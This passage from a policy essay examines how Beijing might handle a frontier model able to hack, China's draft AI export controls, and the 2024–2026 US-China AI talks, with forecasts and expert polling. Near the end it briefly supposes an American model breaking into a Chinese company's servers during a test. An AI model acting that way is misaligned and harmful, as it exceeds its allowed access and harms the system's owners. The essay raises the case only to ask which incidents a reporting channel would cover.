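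Ding is criticising Anthropic, and his point about timelines weakens Schneider's argument less, because that argument doesn't require AGI by 2028. Ding's point about the downsides of the controls is a bigger problem for Schneider, who wants a compute lead for 10 or 20 years but is confident of it for only five. The controls could help China close the gap after that. However, we can learn little about hacking from the history of electricity, because a hacker can use a new model at once, without waiting for an economy or an army to reorganise around it.

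### Control, harness, govern

Schneider's case for patience depends most on Beijing acting when it becomes alarmed. Sheehan described how the Party has handled new technologies before in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a conversation from May 2026. He calls the pattern "control, harness, govern":

- **Control:** the Party first deals with threats to its grip on information. Online, this included a 2013 crackdown on influential bloggers and legal liability for some posts that users shared 500 times. For AI, it meant rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots between 2021 and 2023.
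- **Harness:** once officials feel secure, they push the technology into the economy. "Internet Plus" did this from about 2014, and AI+ follows the same formula.
- **Govern:** they then address wider harms. For the internet, this brought laws on cybersecurity and personal data, and later the crackdown on big technology companies. Sheehan thinks AI is just entering this phase, with rules in April 2026 on chatbots that imitate people.

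The pattern gives some support to Schneider's view. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at Biden's National Security Council, said in the same conversation that he saw no way for the AI industry to avoid a broader crackdown. The government also has the means to act. In 2023, companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote rules and processed the first approvals. Developers now test their models before release and give the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main AI regulator, access to them. Most of the tests concern political and social content, but Sheehan expects the CAC to add tests of hacking ability. The CAC has already made the start-up MiniMax add safeguards against writing malicious code.

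Schneider's argument has a gap, though, because Beijing could protect China without protecting anyone else. Sheehan thinks it might repair Chinese systems first and then let companies publish the weights, keeping the commercial and diplomatic benefits of openness. Beijing would then have responded to the alarm, but Americans would still have to deal with the model.

### Three ways Beijing might respond

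In *China's Mythos Moment*, an essay published the day after Xi's WAIC speech, ChinaTalk's staff tried to work out what Beijing would do. They imagined a Mythos-level model from Z.ai, called GLM 6, and wrote three stories about it. The essay shares its title with the podcast.

If the release is open, Z.ai publishes the weights within hours, and a few days later security specialists discover what the model can do. Beijing examines later models more strictly but can't recall this one.

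With staged release, ministries and state companies get the model first, then trusted private companies. Officials keep evaluating it because nobody wants to take the blame for releasing it. The public eventually gets a weakened version.

Under state secrecy, the government keeps the full model to itself indefinitely and allows the public only a weakened version. It uses the full model to hack poorly defended countries.

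Each writer estimated how likely these outcomes were:

| Writer | Open release | Staged release | State secrecy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jordan Schneider | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib Zakaria | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily Ottinger | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |

Schneider thinks openness brings China rather vague benefits, such as good publicity, while harming a powerful security state that doesn't want to hand out hacking tools. But he doubts full nationalisation, because he thinks Xi has learned from the earlier crackdown that the state can't produce breakthroughs by itself. Zakaria gives more weight to the government's behaviour, since it had let Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 appear without any obvious scrutiny. He adds in *Kimi and Xi* that officials would have to know a model was exceptional before deciding to keep it secret, and he doesn't think they test for that. Ottinger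 expects the Party to want Chinese programmers to have the best tools, which makes permanent secrecy unattractive.

Zhang thinks releasing models without restrictions would be out of character for a government as cautious as China's. She notes that in June a vice minister paraphrased Xi as wanting to "manage and control risks" and "strengthen prevention". China also has a long record of keeping strategic projects secret. It classified its early nuclear, missile and satellite work, and under Mao it built whole cities in remote regions to hide defence industries. Zhang argues that a model would be easier to hide than a factory because satellite images don't show which chips a data centre holds or how busy they are. She replies to Zakaria that the CAC talks to the labs so often that it would probably know about an exceptional model before its release.

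One serious difficulty, in her view, is that China has few top AI researchers, many of them know one another, and many have worked abroad. Her story therefore has the state partly absorb an existing company instead of building a secret laboratory.

Zhang puts the chance of secrecy at 45% "even though we won't find out", so her forecast is hard to test. A sudden drop in what leading researchers publish, or new limits on their travel, would be some evidence for it. Timing explains little of the difference between her forecast and Zakaria's. Her section describes Xi's speech as still to come, and Zakaria says statements from WAIC raised his estimate for open release, but Zhang defended her scenario again after the speech.

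The stories also show why a response from Beijing might not reassure Washington. In them, the Ministry of State Security uses its early access under staged release to look for flaws it can exploit abroad.

### The October export controls

In August, Webster wrote in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness and control. On 16 October, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covered deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' access to them through APIs.

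The draft would ban exports of tools for generating malicious code and restrict exports of those for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). It would also ban exports of models trained on the most sensitive national data and agents that serve defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Other large models would need a licence if they used at least 10^26 calculations, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten, according to 荣's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026). Kimi K3 is over the two-trillion-parameter threshold.

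China's draft AI export controls would mostly spare open-weight models. The draft exempts technology that is already public, and new open-source releases would get almost automatic licences, according to 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*. Stan (2026) links the 玉渊谭天 account to the state broadcaster CCTV in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered under the interim rules and gone ahead with open-source releases and foreign licensing. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 at about the same time.

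Until the final list takes effect, companies must register the specified exports in advance, EconoTimes reported. Registration could give Beijing some of the early warning that Zakaria thought it lacked, but none of the three conditions for large models measures how well a model can hack.

Sheehan had anticipated something like this in July, after Reuters reported that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the best models. He suggested that the Commerce Ministry might want a veto over deals like Meta's attempt to buy Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore. Beijing blocked that purchase in April, and 荣 says the case helped bring about the new controls. The draft therefore looks more like an attempt to keep valuable technology under Chinese control than a reaction to dangerous models.

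So far, events best fit the view that China will keep releasing its models openly. They don't refute Schneider, whose forecast covered two years and concerned a Mythos-level model. The draft also gives Beijing a tool it could use later. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that China is keeping its open models available for now while making clear that it can cut them off.

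Schneider told Mallaby in July that the American lead in models had shrunk to five or six months, from nine to 12 two months earlier. If that lead also held for hacking, a Chinese model would have matched Mythos by about October, six months after Anthropic announced it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, had expected this to happen in February 2027. On either estimate, defenders have had most of the time that the American lead could give them to prepare for a Chinese model at Mythos's level.

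## What can official US-China talks on AI achieve?

Schneider would let Beijing reach its own conclusions about dangerous models rather than force a deal. The two governments have held talks anyway, first under Biden and now under Trump. By late 2026, the talks had produced one agreed sentence about nuclear weapons, a new dialogue and a promised channel for reporting AI incidents.

### Geneva, May 2024

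Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023 that their officials should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. It included people from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency and the Party's foreign affairs office.

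The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said the Americans had raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese account, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, left out that accusation. It said China wanted the United Nations to lead on global AI governance and had taken a "stern stance" on American restrictions, a complaint the American account omitted. The talks produced no decisions or joint statement. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) said people had expected this.

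Americans have since blamed a mismatch between the delegations. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) writes that the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say the discussion drifted into politics and trade as a result. The official lists don't fully fit this account, because China also sent people from the agencies that regulate AI and fund its development. The mismatch probably had more to do with who led each delegation and what they wanted. Chinese officials regarded the chip controls as the main AI problem between the two countries, and the Americans did not intend to trade them for safety promises.

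In August 2024 China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, and Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, agreed to hold more AI talks, according to Trivium China's *Wang and Sullivan agree to more AI talks* (2024). Two years later, the two governments had still held only one round of AI talks, the Geneva meeting.

### A sentence about nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States had made this commitment alone in 2022. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, noted that in the month of the Geneva talks an American official was urging China to match it.

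The Geneva dialogue may have contributed to the agreement, but it was at most one stage in a longer negotiation between senior officials. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) writes that the agreed sentence took more than a year to negotiate, so work on it must have begun before Geneva. He also says that Geneva had no significant results, though it did identify risks that needed more work. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a 2026 newsletter from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, gives Geneva more credit, saying that the dialogue "produced" the agreement.

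Sullivan says such an obvious sentence took so long to agree on because Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and because accepting it meant visibly departing from the position of Russia, which had opposed similar language in international bodies.

Jake Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI, but worried about two nuclear powers being unable to agree on anything in this area, according to the White House's *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). MacCarthy and Schonander go further and argue that both governments would have kept people in charge anyway, so they negotiated only when and where to say so. The sentence the governments agreed on also covers only the decision to use the weapons, so an AI system could still feed a false warning to the person deciding. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua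 University, as summarised by Concordia AI, thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on more detailed red lines.

### What Gewirtz and Sheehan expected

ChinaTalk published its interview with Julian Gewirtz and Matt Sheehan as Trump's Beijing summit began in May 2026. Gewirtz recalled that when Biden's officials first tried to put AI safety on the leaders' agenda, Beijing gave them "the cold shoulder". Chinese officials resented the export controls and disliked discussing safety amid growing competition. They changed their minds after deciding that the world expected the two powers to show leadership and that they would lose little by talking. Gewirtz said that "whether we wore them down or won them over", the leaders did eventually discuss AI safety.

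The Americans then lost interest under the new Trump administration, which Gewirtz said had mocked AI safety until Claude Mythos made the danger concrete. He thought Mythos also showed that a country can't escape the risks by getting far enough ahead, because more capable models create more ways to do harm. He still didn't expect much from the leaders, who he thought would probably agree that AI matters and leave the details to others.

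Sheehan's expectations were also low. His impression, which he said wasn't based on inside information, was that Washington was pushing the subject and Beijing was going along. He doubted that the two countries would strike a "grand bargain" in which each held back if the other did, or reliably use a hotline when something went wrong. Chinese officials seemed undecided about misuse and loss of control. A government-backed framework had given these risks more space in 2025 than in 2024, but people involved told him that they didn't yet know what they thought about them.

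He would focus on working-level talks about how to test models. He thinks Chinese companies test for extreme risks much less thoroughly than American ones, partly because they are busy complying with their own government's rules. Better Chinese tests would protect Americans too, since a dangerous Chinese model could harm people anywhere.

However, a test for a dangerous ability can also help a developer build that ability. A hacking test, for example, consists of problems and a way to mark the answers, and a developer can use both to train a model to hack. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives this example and suggests discussing less technical matters instead, such as incident reporting, in which China has more regulatory experience. It also cites a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union for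 locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear launches. The United States refused to share this technology with Pakistan, partly for fear that Pakistan would then keep its weapons closer to readiness.

Sheehan thinks fairly high-level information can be shared safely. Singer would discuss how to organise red teams, the people who try to make a model misbehave, but not the prompts that extract sensitive data or specialist knowledge of biology. That limit seems sensible, although the withheld details may be what would most improve a weak test. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports some Chinese experts' concern that joint testing could become a way to spy on Chinese companies, and that any inspection of a model's internals would probably cross a red line.

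### Does Beijing fear terrorists with AI?

Sheehan also suggested, in what he called a "half-baked take", that Americans are quick to use the example of terrorists with bioweapons to make AI risks vivid because they see their country as a target for attackers from all over the world. He said Chinese officials think of terrorists as mainly domestic and worry about the United States as the foreign enemy.

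Schneider and Gewirtz both called it a bad take. Schneider pointed out that, by some accounts, fear of extremist influence from abroad had helped set off the crackdown in Xinjiang. Gewirtz said he could think of no regime more inclined to plan for the worst case than Xi's. He thought Chinese officials were less worried about AI and bioweapons because they doubted that AI added much to what attackers could already do. He thought this might be changing. Sheehan agreed that the regime was paranoid but said its paranoia was directed at other states.

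This matters because the American agenda for the new talks centers on what Bessent called "halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors. If Sheehan is right, Washington is asking China to restrict its models mainly for America's benefit, and Beijing could reasonably ask for chips in return. But if Chinese officials already fear attacks by non-state actors, as Gewirtz thinks, they need only convincing evidence of what the models can do, which technical talks could provide.

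Later statements from China give Gewirtz and Schneider some support. The chair's statement at WAIC in July called for cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminals. In September, Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua, called misuse by non-state actors "the clearest opportunity for early cooperation" (Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). But she isn't an official, and she says that Beijing has yet to set out a public agenda of its own. Her examples of misuse include fraud and deepfakes as well as cyberattacks and biological misuse. The two governments could therefore agree to discuss non-state actors while one is mostly concerned about bioterrorism and the other about fraud.

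### Kimmel's poll

In September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, ChinaTalk published a guest piece by Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who did the research as a fellow at GovAI, an AI policy institute. He had asked 13 people which subjects official talks should cover. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety or in Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts.

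Each person rated 12 topics from 1 to 5 on feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that an official dialogue could make meaningful progress on the topic, given all the ways such dialogues fail. Value meant how much the topic mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

Both groups broadly thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility. One was nuclear risk, on which the governments already had a statement. The other was using new models to find and fix flaws in open-source software, the freely shared code that companies in both countries rely on. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

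Four topics led when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

- the risk that current or near-future models could enable CBRNe threats, meaning chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive ones;
- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks specific to non-state actors;
- renewed discussion of nuclear risk.

Kimmel thinks the first three did well because experts can discuss them technically and the two governments' interests mostly align. He suggests a working group that starts by sharing information and moves on to closer cooperation. But none of the three got above 50% for feasibility from people who had negotiated with China. That group did put repairing open-source software above 50%, though it missed the top four.

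The officials had reasons for pessimism. China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. During the spy balloon crisis of 2023, the American defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a special telephone link, but the Chinese military didn't connect the call. Kimmel expects an AI hotline could fail the same way. He is also sceptical of "Plan A", a scenario in which the two countries declare their compute and pause AI training by 2029. China is building up its nuclear forces instead of negotiating while it is behind, he writes, and may treat AI similarly.

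The poll usefully summarizes what some experienced people think, but 13 people are too few to establish how the 12 topics really rank. If one former official had changed a rating by one point, the officials' average would have moved by a seventh of a point. Kimmel found the officials through his own professional contacts, and the Track II participants through contacts and referrals. The officials had all served in the US government, so the poll provides little evidence of what Beijing would find feasible.

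Kimmel took some of the poll's topics from *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy documents to find common ground, and set aside subjects that seemed too sensitive. It also recommended official talks on dangerous capabilities and non-state actors, so it is not very surprising that similar topics did well in the poll.

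### The hawks' objections

Kimmel reports several objections to talks from people who think China itself is the main AI risk, including that Beijing gains from long negotiations that delay any change. He adds that both governments might want talks without results so they can look responsible, fill out a summit announcement or hold off binding rules.

Another objection is that the two governments use the same words differently. When Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean protecting users or protecting China's own technology from foreigners. Critics also cite broken promises on trade and hacking. In 2015 Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets with the intent of giving companies an advantage. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. The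 critics' other complaints are about distillation, open-weight models and the authoritarian values built into Chinese AI.

He calls these "fair points" but doesn't think they rule out cooperation. The two governments already discuss export controls in economic talks, and he thinks they should keep the subject there. They will never agree about censorship, so he thinks Washington should develop countermeasures and promote American AI abroad. But the two countries can still work together on some dangers that threaten them both.

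This is a better answer to the claim that there is nothing worth discussing than to the charge of stalling. MacCarthy and Schonander answer that charge better. They adopt Sheehan's idea of work in "parallel", in which each government improves its own safety measures and shares what it has learned without waiting for the other's concessions. Beijing would then gain little by dragging out the talks, as long as Washington didn't postpone other measures to keep them going. But Xiao wants both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, which is close to such a postponement.

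The parallel approach also limits what the talks can achieve. MacCarthy and Schonander would not use them to press China to restrict its open-weight models, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its AI industry. Such talks might help Chinese developers recognize when a model is dangerous, but they wouldn't produce the deal on open-weight models that Mallaby wanted.

### Three meetings in 2026

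Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. China's Foreign Ministry then announced that he and Xi had agreed to establish an official AI dialogue. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit covered Boeing aircraft, beef and rare earths, but did not mention AI. Bessent gave the American account of the planned talks. He spoke of a "protocol" on best practices to keep models away from non-state actors and said talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they did not. In late July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that officials were planning them for September. Kimmel still called the details "scant" that month, though he thought the leaders had created a real opening.

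The US and China put more in writing when they met in Washington in late September. They established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on "risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) They also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that both governments announced the channel, so the evidence for it doesn't come from only one side.

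Kimmel had hoped that the leaders would at least affirm that catastrophic AI risks require talks between the two countries. An exchange of views on risks and benefits is a weaker commitment. The channel could still be valuable, because a government might mistake a malfunctioning AI agent for a deliberate attack, as Xiao warns. But it isn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each government would tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. If an American company's model broke into a Chinese company's servers during a test, Washington might not know whether it was supposed to call. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

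Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, around a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Xi urged the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

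This agreement appears to go much further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the press reported it from Bessent's remarks to CNBC, and its scope is uncertain. Bessent spoke of "any" military decisions, while *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an agreement that AI shouldn't launch major strikes on its own. The narrower version might allow a drone to choose a single target without human approval. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Their officials needed more than a year to agree on one sentence about nuclear weapons, and this subject is harder because both militaries already use AI.
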